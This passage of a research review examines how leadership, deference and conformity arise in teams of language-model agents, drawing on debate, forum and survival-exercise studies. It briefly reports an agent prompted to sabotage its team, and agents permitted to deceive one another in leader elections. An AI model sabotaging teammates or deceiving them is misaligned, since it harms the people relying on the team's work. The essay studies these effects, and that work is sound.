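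This result matters for any experiment that mixes strong and weak models. If agents can see which model each teammate runs on, they may side with their own family, and a researcher could mistake this for a response to ability. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) raises the same concern. In its tests, which used single rounds and scripted peers, a meaningless group label affected a model's conformity more than a real difference in architecture did. Giving each agent its own neutral name, such as a number, would avoid the problem.

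The alternative to shuffling names is to remove them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, did this for debates in which each agent sees its own previous answer and one peer's. When the two answers differ, the agent may switch to the peer's answer or keep its own. The gap between the rates of switching and keeping has two parts in their model:

gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on the label "peer" − weight on the label "self")] / total belief

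The first part depends on the agent's assessment of the answers, and the second only on who gave them. Without labels, the agent can't tell which answer is its own, so the second part disappears. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels, the gap for Qwen-32B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 0.608 to 0.024, so nearly all of the model's tendency to switch had come from the labels.

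A similar subtraction could measure how much of a leader's influence comes from its name, by comparing how often teammates carry out the same plans with and without the name attached. Choi and colleagues compared only an agent's own answer with a peer's, so their figures don't show whether agents favour one peer over another. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) offers some evidence that agents can favour particular peers. Its experiments included aliases that kept agents from recognising one another, and it concludes that an individual's reputation overrides its group label where the model can keep track of that reputation.

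Removing names altogether would also stop some leaders from organising their teammates, because nobody can assign a task to "agent 3" on a forum without names. The software could instead hide only the author of each post and leave the names inside the instructions. Teammates could then read their instructions without knowing who wrote them.

### Moving a leader among random groups

Even a complete set of quotas and swaps doesn't measure organising skill. A team may do well because its leader divides the work sensibly, because the leader is good at the task, or because its members were lucky, and a single run can't separate these causes. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) separated them by putting the same leader in charge of several randomly chosen groups and measuring how much better those groups did than the leader's own abilities would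 predict.

In their study, 249 people each led six groups of three human followers and, separately, six groups of three GPT-4o followers. The groups solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine, and each member held some clues that nobody else had. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues, decide which answers remained possible and give a probability for each.

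Beforehand, the researchers had tested how well each leader solved similar puzzles alone, how fast the leader typed and how the leader did on an intelligence test. They used these results to predict the group's score. The leader's skill is then the average surplus:

leadership skill = average over the leader's groups of (actual score − predicted score)

Suppose a leader's own abilities predict a score of 60, and the leader's six groups score 72, 61, 70, 66, 74 and 65. The average is 68, so the leader adds 8 points. Random assignment keeps leaders from looking good by choosing good followers, and averaging over six groups reduces the effect of luck. The remaining luck makes leaders look more different than they are, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate real differences from noise.

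Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a group's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or about 0.55 after adjustment for the leader's own abilities. So most of the benefit did not come from the leader being good at the puzzles. It did not come from talking more either, since the number of words a leader wrote had no association with leadership skill. Good leaders did ask more questions, and their groups took more turns in conversation. People who led humans well also tended to lead the GPT-4o followers well, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for measurement error, or 0.69 after adjustment for the leaders' own abilities.

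But Weidmann and colleagues appointed their leaders, so the experiment measures who leads well and can't show who would have taken charge. Those may well be different people. In the same study, people who overrated their own performance were more willing to lead, while people who judged it accurately contributed more to their human groups. The evidence that accurate self-judgment helped was weaker with the GPT-4o followers. The groups also exchanged information only through their leader, so a forum team, whose members can read each other's results, may gain less from a good leader.

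To apply the method to language-model teams, researchers would need to let leaders emerge first, and then appoint those agents, along with others picked at random, to lead new groups with randomly chosen members. If the emergent leaders produced no larger surplus than the random picks, they would have gained their position without being better organisers.

If the agents are copies of one model, a leader moved to a new group with an empty context window is the same as any other copy and can't have special skill. The researchers would have to move the leader's notes as well, and give the randomly chosen agents notes from their own earlier runs. If only the former leader's groups improved, whatever made it a good organiser would be in its notes.

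## Whether agents follow the most capable member

Pappu and colleagues come close to testing the competence claim, because they mix models of different ability in teams and know how well each model does alone. Every agent gets one turn per round, so a talkative agent can write longer messages but can't speak more often. The researchers recorded whose answers prevailed, not who gave instructions, so their results are direct evidence about deference but only indirect evidence about leadership.

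Each team of four agents discusses a question for four rounds and then votes, with ties settled at random. The agents speak in a new random order each round, and each sees the whole conversation so far when it speaks. An expert has only one of the four votes, so it usually needs followers to win the vote.

### Mixed teams on exam questions

In one half of the study, the teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by specialists) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Pappu and colleagues picked the teams in advance so that the members would differ in ability. The newest members, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were released in 2025, while the MATH-500 team has only older models.

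| Benchmark (percent correct) | Each member alone | Vote without discussion | After discussion | After discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | GPT-5 86.5, o3-mini 80, GPT-4o 73.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku 69 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini 78, Claude Opus 4 76, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.5, GPT-4o 53.5 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5 52, GPT-4o 35, Claude Sonnet 4.5 33.5, Claude Opus 4 32.5 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
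| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 29, Claude Opus 4 15, o4-mini 14, Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini 73.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku 59.5, Claude 3 Haiku 37.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The headline result is a relative synergy gap that ranges from 6.3 percent on MMLU Pro to 41.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. On these benchmarks, "the expert" is whichever agent answered a given question correctly, so it can change from one question to the next. The gap therefore measures how far a team fell short of the share of questions that at least one member got right, rather than how far it fell short of its best member's score.

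On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28, which is 41 percent below the reference score of 47.5. Always adopting GPT-5's answers would have raised the score only to 29, a gap of 39 percent. On MMLU Pro, the same strategy would have left a gap of 5.8 percent, compared with the actual 6.3. These gaps are therefore poor evidence that agents ignore their most capable member. They mostly show that weaker models sometimes correctly answer questions that the strongest one gets wrong.

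Four of the five teams did nearly as well as their single best model. They fell short by half a point on MMLU Pro, one point on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and two points on GPQA Diamond. With 100 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The discussions also seem to have moved the teams towards their strongest member, GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote without discussion got 14 percent right, about what the three weaker models score alone. Discussion doubled this to 28 percent. If all four agents began with different answers, GPT-5 would have needed to persuade only one other agent for its answer to get the most votes. The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller, between two and seven points.

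MATH-500 is the exception. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5 alone, but its team scored only 63, barely better than a vote without discussion. Perhaps older models are worse at recognising a better solution. But this was one team on one benchmark, and the cause could equally lie in the mathematics problems.

### Finding the expert and using it

Pappu and colleagues also ran teams that they told which agent was the expert on each question. This let them divide the shortfall into two parts:

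identification gap = team's score when it knows the expert − team's score when it doesn't

leveraging gap = expert's score − team's score when it knows the expert

The first part, identification, is the loss from not knowing whom to follow, and the second, leveraging, is the loss from not following an agent the team knows to be the expert. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the second is the main failure, but their benchmark results support this only in part. If the expert's score is taken to be the share of questions that at least one member got right, identification accounts for the larger loss on MATH-500 (12 points, against 4 for leveraging), SimpleQA (9 against 2.3) and GPQA Diamond (7 against 5.8). Leveraging accounts for the larger loss on Humanity's Last Exam (11.5 against 8) and on MMLU Pro, where naming the expert didn't help.

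The study's conclusion also attributes the 6.3 to 41.1 percent shortfall to teams that knew who the expert was, but those figures come from teams that didn't know. The shortfall for teams that did know was 3.7 to 24.2 percent. Four of those five teams beat their best single model, because the researchers had in effect told them when to trust a different model.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Pappu and colleagues used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, to find the instructions that worked best. For SimpleQA, it produced a prompt telling the agents that the expert's answer was known to be correct, a much stronger claim than naming an expert. For GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, it kept the original prompt, which simply called one agent the relative expert on the topic. That prompt raised the scores by 7 and 12 points, so these agents did respond to a plain statement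 about who was most capable.

### One agent with all the knowledge

The evidence that leveraging is the main failure comes mostly from the other half of the study, which used three exercises from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent receives the official experts' reasoning about every item, while the others rely on what they already know. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. The information they all share points to the wrong ranking, and only one agent has the facts that correct it.

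All these teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, or both, two small models from 2024. Some teams were four copies of one model, so the expert differed from its teammates only in the information it was given, much like the member who got Riecken's hint.

The score is an error, so lower is better. It adds up how far each item is from its correct place, so an item ranked third that belongs first adds two. The gap is (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error. In the moon exercise, the expert alone had an error of about 15, while the teams averaged 25.1 when they didn't know who the expert was and 25.4 when they did. In Lost at Sea, naming the expert lowered the teams' error only from 31.8 to 30.6, while the expert alone had an error of 20 to 21. Naming the expert helped more in Student Body President, where the teams' error fell from 6.1 to 4.6, but the expert alone had an error of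 about 2.5.

Pappu and colleagues tested whether discussion was causing the errors by giving all four agents the expert's information. In the moon exercise, these teams had an error of 16.2, close to the single expert's, and in the other two exercises they did slightly better than one expert. Each team composition had only three runs, but the moon-exercise error was much higher, at 25.4, when three members knew less than the fourth.

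The results were less uniform when the researchers divided the expert information among the agents and told the team who knew what. The moon teams still had more than double the expert's error. In Student Body President, however, the gap fell to 17.3 percent with a standard error of 17.7, which is compatible with no gap. Agents may find it easier to defer on one candidate than to accept a colleague's full ranking.

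The agents failed to defer even though they were instructed to adopt the expert's complete ranking as a starting point, change it only for clear reasons, and avoid averaging. In a further test on the moon exercise, GEPA found a prompt that described copying the expert exactly as the safest strategy. That prompt cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own 13.6. These models can therefore follow an expert, but they needed something close to an order to do so, and a team that copies one member has little reason to hold a discussion. The human Mastermind players of Bonner and colleagues followed their most capable member without such an order.

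### Following the wrong agent or nobody

A team can waste its expert's knowledge by following a less capable member or by following nobody. Suppose the expert ranks a heating unit 13th, and the other three agents rank it 3rd, 4th and 8th. The team might settle on 3rd because one agent pressed for it, or on 7th, the average of the four rankings, without anyone leading. Both answers are wrong, but only the first case would support the idea that agents lead through talk or confidence rather than competence.

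Pappu and colleagues' transcripts suggest that teams mostly follow nobody. In one moon exercise, two agents wanted to rank the heating unit higher. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. A teammate said there were arguments on both sides and proposed 8th place as a compromise. The teammates knew which agent was the expert and had heard its reasons, but they still treated its view as one opinion among several.

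To find out how common this was, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in 30 conversations per exercise. Two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94 percent of the labels. Gaps were larger in teams whose members proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 in the moon exercise and 0.69 in Student Body President) and smaller in teams whose members deferred to the expert more often (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions to the others. The results for Lost at Sea were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

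These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. A team whose members disagree strongly at the start has more to compromise on, and it may also end up further from the right answer whatever its members say. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the models tend to compromise because they were trained to be agreeable, but note that they didn't test this, which would have required comparing the models with versions without that training.

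When a question has a single right answer, agents can't compromise, so a team that follows nobody ends with a split vote. The most common answer then wins, even if no agent persuaded another.

### Larger teams and a saboteur

If a team gives every member's view equal weight, an expert should matter less as the team grows. Suppose the expert ranks an item 2nd and everyone else ranks it 10th. The average rank is 6th in a team of two, 8th in a team of four and 9th in a team of eight. If the others deferred to the expert, the item would stay 2nd whatever the team's size.

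Pappu and colleagues ran the three exercises with two, four and eight agents. In all three, the shortfall grew with team size, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. The correlations between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. One would expect this if nobody led, though the researchers also suggest that larger teams may find it harder to handle a longer discussion.

In the two survival exercises, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's performance. No other agent had special information. These teams did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur, probably because the other agents diluted the saboteur's suggestions just as they diluted an expert's. The Lost at Sea comparison had only three runs per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

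This is some evidence against the idea that any determined agent can take over a team of equals. But the agents took turns, so the saboteur couldn't speak more often than the others, whereas on a forum it could have posted without that limit.

### Who moves whom in a debate

In debate, a more rigid form of discussion, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after several rounds the team votes. Pappu and colleagues had the same mixed teams debate this way. When no expert was named, the teams got 87 percent right on MMLU Pro, 80 on GPQA Diamond, 48 on SimpleQA, 26 on Humanity's Last Exam and 70 on MATH-500. Each score was 4 to 12 points higher than that of a vote without discussion.

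The debates corrected more team answers than they made wrong. The stronger models probably changed the weaker ones' answers more often than the reverse, because they had more right answers to offer. The totals can't confirm this, because they don't show which agent changed its answer or whose answer it adopted. Naming the expert raised the score by 3 to 5 points on three benchmarks and lowered it by 1 to 3 points on the other two.

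Teams sometimes ended with a wrong answer even though a member had started with the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one member initially had the right answer to 47.5 percent of the questions, but the team answered only 26 percent correctly after debating. By this estimate, teams lost roughly 45 percent of the questions that at least one member had initially answered correctly. The estimate is 23 percent for SimpleQA and 5 percent for MMLU Pro. The true losses would be higher if the teams also found some right answers that no member had at the start.

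But a correct agent whose team answers wrongly may have kept its answer and lost the vote three to one, rather than given way. To tell which happened, researchers would need to compare each agent's first and last answers, both of which Pappu and colleagues' procedure collects. Giving way is also not always a mistake. An agent that knows GPT-5 is usually better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 has good reason to side with GPT-5, even on a question where Claude Sonnet 4.5 happens to guess right and GPT-5 is wrong.

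Agents can also change their answers for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as the labels in Choi and colleagues' debates. A more capable agent may have more influence even when it is wrong, as the larger Qwen model did in Ko and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because it argues better.

In a variant of their usual discussion, Pappu and colleagues let agents stay silent when they had nothing to add. This might have helped the experts if weaker members had stayed silent. Scores rose by 2 to 8 points on three benchmarks, stayed the same on MMLU Pro and fell by 3 points on SimpleQA. The largest gain came from the team of older models on MATH-500, which had done worst in the ordinary discussion.

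### The agent with the best score on a forum

On the forum used by Wang and colleagues, each post has a score, so teammates can see how well its author is doing. If agents deferred to whoever was ahead, that agent should receive more agreement and less rejection than the others. Wang and colleagues tested this on the groundwater task and on a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, using 106,465 posts from 203 runs of the Qwen teams.

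In posts where an agent agreed with or rejected a teammate it named or a post it cited, the agent with the best score at the time received 17.5 percent of the agreements and 17.5 percent of the rejections. Its ratio of agreements to rejections was therefore the same as that of its teammates combined. Being ahead didn't make an agent's claims any more likely to win agreement.

We can't tell from the 17.5 percent alone whether the agent in front got unusual attention, because the teams had between two and 32 members, so an equal share could be anywhere from 50 percent to about 3 percent. Wang and colleagues do compare reading with an equal share, and they found that agents prefer to read successful teammates, but only slightly. Teammates read the best scorer's posts 1.26 times as much as an equal share and the worst scorers' posts 0.85 times as much. In a team of ten, that would be 12.6 percent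 of the reading for the best scorer and 8.5 percent for one of the worst.

Agents are much quicker to copy a successful solution than to follow the teammate who found it. In one groundwater team of nine, an agent posted a new best answer, and six of its eight teammates submitted the same answer within ten minutes. Eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Submitting a teammate's solution became a habit in 61 percent of the groundwater teams, but in only 11 percent of teams across all tasks. An agent risks little by copying a high-scoring answer, because the judge will confirm the score. Accepting a teammate's plan for the next few hours takes more trust, and agents seem to place little of that trust in a teammate for having the best score. In the one run with an emergent leader that Wang and colleagues read in full, the agent that took charge was not the one that had made the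 breakthrough.

Because the agents are copies of one model, these figures measure how well each agent did during a run, not lasting differences in ability. Every agent in this setting can also test claims for itself, which may be why agents agree or disagree with a claim without much regard for its author's rank.

### An older team with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, put agents in a simulated home to do chores such as preparing afternoon tea. Each agent saw only what was in its own room and had to learn the rest from messages. One GPT-4 agent worked with two GPT-3.5-turbo agents. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is an early example of a team with one clearly stronger member.

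When nobody was in charge, more than half of this team's messages fell into a category that the researchers call leadership and assistance. This count is not evidence that GPT-4, the strongest model, emerged as the leader. The category also includes requests for help, and Guo and colleagues describe telling others what to do as a general habit of language-model agents, not just GPT-4. A team in which everyone gives instructions doesn't yet have a leader, and in the study's leaderless teams, two agents sometimes gave a third conflicting orders.

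Guo and colleagues then appointed leaders. The mixed team took an average of 81.1 steps to finish without a leader, 73.3 with GPT-4 leading and 75.7 with GPT-3.5-turbo leading. Results varied by around 16 steps from run to run, so the difference between the two leaders is too small to mean much. In teams of five, GPT-4 had a larger advantage (39.7 steps against 48.5). But when GPT-4 worked with two copies of Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, the team took 83.7 steps under GPT-4 and 76 under Llama. The stronger model wasn't reliably the better leader, even when leaders were appointed.

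The researchers also told the agents that they could correct the leader. When GPT-3.5-turbo led the mixed team and GPT-4 was among the agents that could correct it, the average fell from 75.7 to 72.3 steps. When GPT-4 led and only GPT-3.5-turbo agents could correct it, the average rose from 73.3 to 85.7 steps. This would fit if corrections help only when they come from a more capable agent, but the results varied too much between runs to rule out chance.

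### What agents vote for

Elections are another way to find out what agents want in a leader. In a team of three GPT-4 agents, Guo and colleagues had the members choose a new leader about every nine steps. Agents nominated others about five times as often as themselves. Sometimes they cited a sign of the nominee's success, such as having just found an item the team needed. One agent nominated another for being the first to suggest a search strategy, but the nominee had not done so. In most cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether a vote had any good reason behind it.

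Faulkner and colleagues studied votes more systematically, but they varied the candidates' motives, not their competence. In the basic version, eight agents harvest a shared resource that grows back unless they take too much. Four are candidates, and the other four vote. The researchers prompted the candidates to be altruistic (putting the group first even at their own expense), prosocial (seeking a good result for the group), individualistic (seeking their own gain) or competitive (trying to outdo the others). Voters read the candidates' plans in random order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now dated.

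Voters strongly preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates. When all four types stood for election, these candidates received three to four votes per cycle, while competitive ones often received none. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, individualistic candidates did well under some conditions, especially when the prompt allowed agents to deceive one another.

Concern for the group also helps make a leader effective in this task, because a group that takes too much loses its resource. When Faulkner and colleagues gave GPT-4o groups a fixed leader and told the agents to be truthful, the groups harvested an average of 221 units under a prosocial leader, 182 under an altruistic one, 165 under an individualistic one and 101 under a competitive one. Groups without a leader harvested 118. GPT-4o voters often favoured the altruist, which was a sensible choice but not the best one, since the prosocial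 leader produced the larger harvest. But all the candidates in a simulation ran on the same model, so the votes can't show whether agents would choose a more capable model over a weaker one.

Candidates who lost elections still held the group's attention, and agents kept discussing their ideas while voting for someone else's plan. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents referred to one another in discussion or chose one another to speak next. In groups with all four types, competitive candidates scored 63.4 on this measure and prosocial candidates 82.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Where individualistic and competitive candidates outnumbered the prosocial one, the individualists even had more influence than the prosocial candidate by a measure that gives extra weight to attention from prominent agents.

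## Whether the agent that posts most takes charge

Applied to language-model agents, the babble hypothesis predicts that teammates will follow an agent more often if it posts more, even if its posts are no better than theirs. No published study appears to have tested this directly by varying, or even counting, how many posts each agent writes and then checking whom the team followed.

The records for such a test already exist. The forum software of Wang and colleagues logs every post and every read, so a researcher could count each agent's posts in the first hour and see whose plans the team later adopted. Wang and colleagues haven't published such a count. They read only one run with a leader in full, and they report that other agents mentioned the leader, agent_2, in 302 of its 494 posts. This shows how much the team talked about agent_2, but they don't report how many of the posts agent_2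 wrote.

The existing evidence covers only parts of the process, such as what happens when one agent's message gets longer or when several agents hold the same view.

### How posting more could bring influence

An agent that posts more could gain influence even if its teammates are unbiased. Suppose five agents are equally good, and teammates take up one proposal in five, whoever makes it. If one agent makes 30 proposals and the others make five each, six of the ten proposals the team takes up will come from the busiest agent. Wang and colleagues' agents may be receptive enough for this to happen, since they agree with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagree, although agreeing in a post is easier than carrying out a plan.

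A stronger version of the hypothesis is that posting a lot gives each of an agent's proposals more weight. If one agent wrote 60 of the 100 posts a teammate has opened, and the posts are equally long, 60 percent of the forum text in the teammate's context window is in that agent's words and repeats its framing of the problem. If the agent keeps describing one line of search as closed, the teammate may start to reason as if that were settled, because language models tend to adopt the terms of the text they are given. The agent's name also recurs, so it may come up first when the teammate needs someone to ask or follow.

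Posting more can only help an agent take charge if its teammates are swayed by what they read, and there is good evidence that they are. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three copies of a small model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. When an agent changed its answer in a debate, the researchers went back to the point after it had read its peers' posts but before it had written any reasoning, and made it answer immediately. Depending on the model, it already gave its eventual new answer in 49 to 65 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 35 percent in the control condition. So reading an agent's posts could be enough to change a teammate's mind, but we can't tell from this whether more posts would change it further.

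### When one message gets longer

Ko and colleagues come closest to testing the hypothesis, and they cite the research on babble in human groups as a motive. The losses of up to 10 points described earlier were on a benchmark about social bias, when one of five peers argued at greater length for a wrong answer. Length made much less difference on their other two benchmarks. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered the deciding agent's score by 0.3 to 2.7 points on the subject areas of MMLU-Pro, and by 0.9 to 2.5 points on questions about when and how to use software tools.

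A longer message may work better because it contains more reasons. Batra and colleagues tested this by cutting up the messages that agents read in a debate. They measured how far an agent leaned towards a peer's answer:

margin = log(probability of the peer's answer) − log(probability of the agent's own earlier answer)

With Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' answers alone raised the margin by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8. Their reasoning with the final answer removed raised it by 1.31, or a factor of about 3.7. We should therefore expect an agent to gain influence if its posts get longer because it explains itself, but as much because of their content as their length. Ko and colleagues didn't test long, empty messages. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues replaced peers' messages with neutral filler of the same length, but only as a baseline,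 and they don't report how much influence the filler had.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) changed length indirectly, through personality. Two copies of a weaker model debated one stronger model for four rounds, with the stronger model speaking last, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The researchers prompted one side to be either highly extraverted or highly introverted, and extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications. To measure influence, they counted how often each side's initial answer became the final one, using only questions on which the two sides began with different answers and the debate ended with one of those two.

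Agents lost influence whether they were prompted to be extraverted or introverted, even though the extraverted ones wrote longer messages. When the researchers prompted the strong agent, its share of wins fell by 3.0 points if it was extraverted and by 4.1 if it was introverted. When they prompted the weak agents, the weak side's share fell by 3.9 points in both cases. The prompt itself seems to have reduced influence, and the wordier version did at most about one point better. Extraversion prompts also change an agent's tone, so another effect of the prompt could have cancelled out a benefit from length. Still, these results, which cover ten pairs of models and four benchmarks, give little support to the hypothesis that longer messages bring influence.

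### When a claim or a name keeps coming back

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. If language models do the same, an agent could make a claim more credible by posting it repeatedly.

In the debates run by Batra and colleagues, every agent reads its peers' latest responses each round, so agents keep meeting the same views. Among groups that disagreed at the start, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36 percent when agents reconsidered alone. Batra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate amplified errors through repetition. But every agent in these debates speaks once per round, so none repeats itself more than the others. When two agents start with one answer and the third with another, the majority's answer is also the one that comes up most often. Groups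 that began with such a split and became unanimous after three rounds settled on the majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did so because the answer was repeated more or because most agents held it.

There is even less evidence on whether a name gains weight by recurring. Choi and colleagues found in their debates that models respond to the name on a text. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the model's own earlier one, the same words counted for more, by 0.75 to 1.30 on the margin above. In both studies, however, the label distinguished the model itself from a peer. To test the effect of recurrence, researchers would have to compare a peer whose name comes up often with one whose name rarely does.

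### Many posts or many agents

Language models often side with a majority. This doesn't show that an agent gains influence by posting more, because ten agents each posting a claim once is different from one agent posting it ten times.

Ko and colleagues also varied how many of the five peers argued for the wrong answer, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the accuracy of a deciding agent running on Qwen2.5 14B. The numbers in brackets show roughly how many words the misleading peers wrote in total. The last two rows cover questions from the bias benchmark whose text makes the answer clear.

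| Accuracy of the deciding agent (percent) | One misleading peer, one sentence | One misleading peer, three paragraphs | Three misleading peers, one sentence each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.7 (48 words) | 46.0 (274 words) | 31.3 (144 words) |
| Gender questions | 81.4 (53 words) | 71.9 (254 words) | 40.2 (158 words) |
| Race and ethnicity questions | 91.4 (58 words) | 81.2 (253 words) | 48.4 (175 words) |

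On MMLU-Pro, the deciding agent scored less than one point lower with a single misleading peer that wrote 274 words than with one that wrote 48. Three misleading peers that together wrote about half as much lowered its score by 15 points. This comparison is imperfect because each extra misleading peer also replaced one that was trying to answer correctly, but the number of misleading peers clearly mattered much more than the number of words.

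A majority can sway more capable models too. When o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was the deciding agent, its accuracy on ambiguous gender questions fell from 97.5 percent with no misleading peers to 21.5 percent with five.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built the BenchForm benchmark to study this kind of conformity and tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues cite the study for the finding that agents conform more to a larger majority. This effect again depends on how many agents agree, and a single agent can't enlarge a majority by posting more.

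De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied majorities in much larger groups. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly different title. In the procedure ScienceAlert describes, each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then pick one agent at a time, show it what all the others have chosen and ask it to choose again. There is no right answer, the agents remember nothing from earlier rounds, and nobody tells them to agree.

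Most of the ten models, all now old, tended to pick the more popular option, so a small initial lead could grow until the whole group agreed. The researchers use a single number, the majority force, to measure how strongly each model's agents are drawn to the popular choice. This force weakens as the group grows, and beyond a certain size the group practically never reaches agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

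This experiment can't support the babble hypothesis, because each agent has exactly one current choice and so can't take up more of what the others see by talking more. The agents also have no memory, so none can build up influence by sticking to its choice for many rounds. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

An agent also has a good reason to give more weight to more agents, provided they reached their views separately. Batra and colleagues put a number on this for teams of three:

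effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation)

The correlation measures how much the agents tend to be right or wrong together. Three agents count as three voters if it is zero and as a single voter if it is one. On questions where the agents disagreed at the start, three debating agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, while three that reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

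By the same logic, ten posts in which one agent repeats a claim should count as one vote, or slightly more if the agent retested the claim between posts. Researchers could test whether models mistakenly count them as ten by showing a model the same ten posts, once under one name and once under ten different names. Nobody appears to have run that experiment.

### Why a busy agent may go unheard

In the experiments on length, the deciding agent received every message in full. On Wang and colleagues' forum, agents see a list of titles and choose which posts to open. A post's length can't influence agents that don't open it, so length may have little effect there.

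Posting often could still help an agent take charge, because each post's title takes up space in the list. The run led by agent_2 had 494 posts. If every title had used the full 120 characters, the list would have been about 59,000 characters long, or roughly 15,000 tokens. An agent that wrote half of the posts would have supplied half of the titles, whether or not anyone opened the posts.

The software may also shorten long lists of posts. In teams of 64 and 100 agents, Wang and colleagues' software listed only the newest posts and those the reader hadn't opened. An agent that had posted heavily in the first hours would lose most of its place on its teammates' lists once they had read those posts. An agent that kept posting would always have something near the top, and any posts its teammates ignored would stay on their lists. Shortening lists this way therefore removes the benefit of having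 posted a lot in the past and may increase the benefit of posting steadily.

Scores are probably a stronger check on empty talk. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues described a peer to the reader as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave the peer a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised the margin by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model, while changing the status raised it by only 0.01 to 0.79. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all. The score that Wang and colleagues' software attaches to every post is also a kind of record, so an agent with a low score shows its failure each time it posts. If the other agents respond to scores in the same way, those posts would have less influence.

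Forum agents may not respond to a displayed score the way Batra and colleagues' readers did. In the forum teams, the agent with the best score didn't get a better ratio of agreement to rejection than its teammates. Forum agents can also submit a claimed solution to the judge and see what it scores, while Batra and colleagues' readers had no comparable test. For claims that the judge can score, this test may do more than the displayed score to keep a talkative agent from misleading its team. Many plans and instructions can't be tested so quickly, so talkativeness could matter more for those.

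Attention can also work against an agent instead of earning it trust. *Time to Talk* (2025) describes games of Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents and regularly vote to remove a suspect. Groups of human players played with one language-model agent, and the most talkative players were significantly more likely to be voted out. This is only indirect evidence about agents, since most of the players were people and Mafia rewards suspicion.

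### Every team has a busiest poster

Posting most is not enough to make an agent the leader, in the sense of giving most of the instructions to named teammates throughout a run. Almost every team has an agent that posts more than the others, but Wang and colleagues found such a leader in only five of 707 runs. Being the most competent is not enough either, since every team also has a best scorer.

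Posting more could still improve an agent's chances of taking charge. In many of these teams, the members may have posted about equally, so no agent stood out. The published totals don't break the posts down by agent. Even a count for each agent wouldn't show whether posting more helps an agent take charge, because giving instructions also adds to the count.

Experiments so far have shown that a longer argument from one peer can make a model more likely to accept a wrong answer, by about ten percentage points at most and often by almost nothing. They don't show whether posting more often has a similar effect, or whether an agent that can sway an answer can also direct a team's work for hours, so both of these are inferences.

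## Whether speaking first or sounding confident brings influence

An agent that posts little can still sway its teammates by posting early or sounding confident. The two often go together, since an agent with no doubts has little reason to wait. An early proposal reaches other agents before they have formed a view, while confident wording may make them trust a claim more.

### How an opening answer steers the rest

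Suppose three agents have to find out why a machine has stopped. The first posts that the pump has failed and gives two reasons. If the second agent reads this before doing any work, the pump is the only explanation in its context window, and it will probably test the pump before considering other causes. The third agent then reads two posts about the pump. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of judgments to stay close to the first value or idea encountered. If the agents had worked alone, they might have named three different causes.

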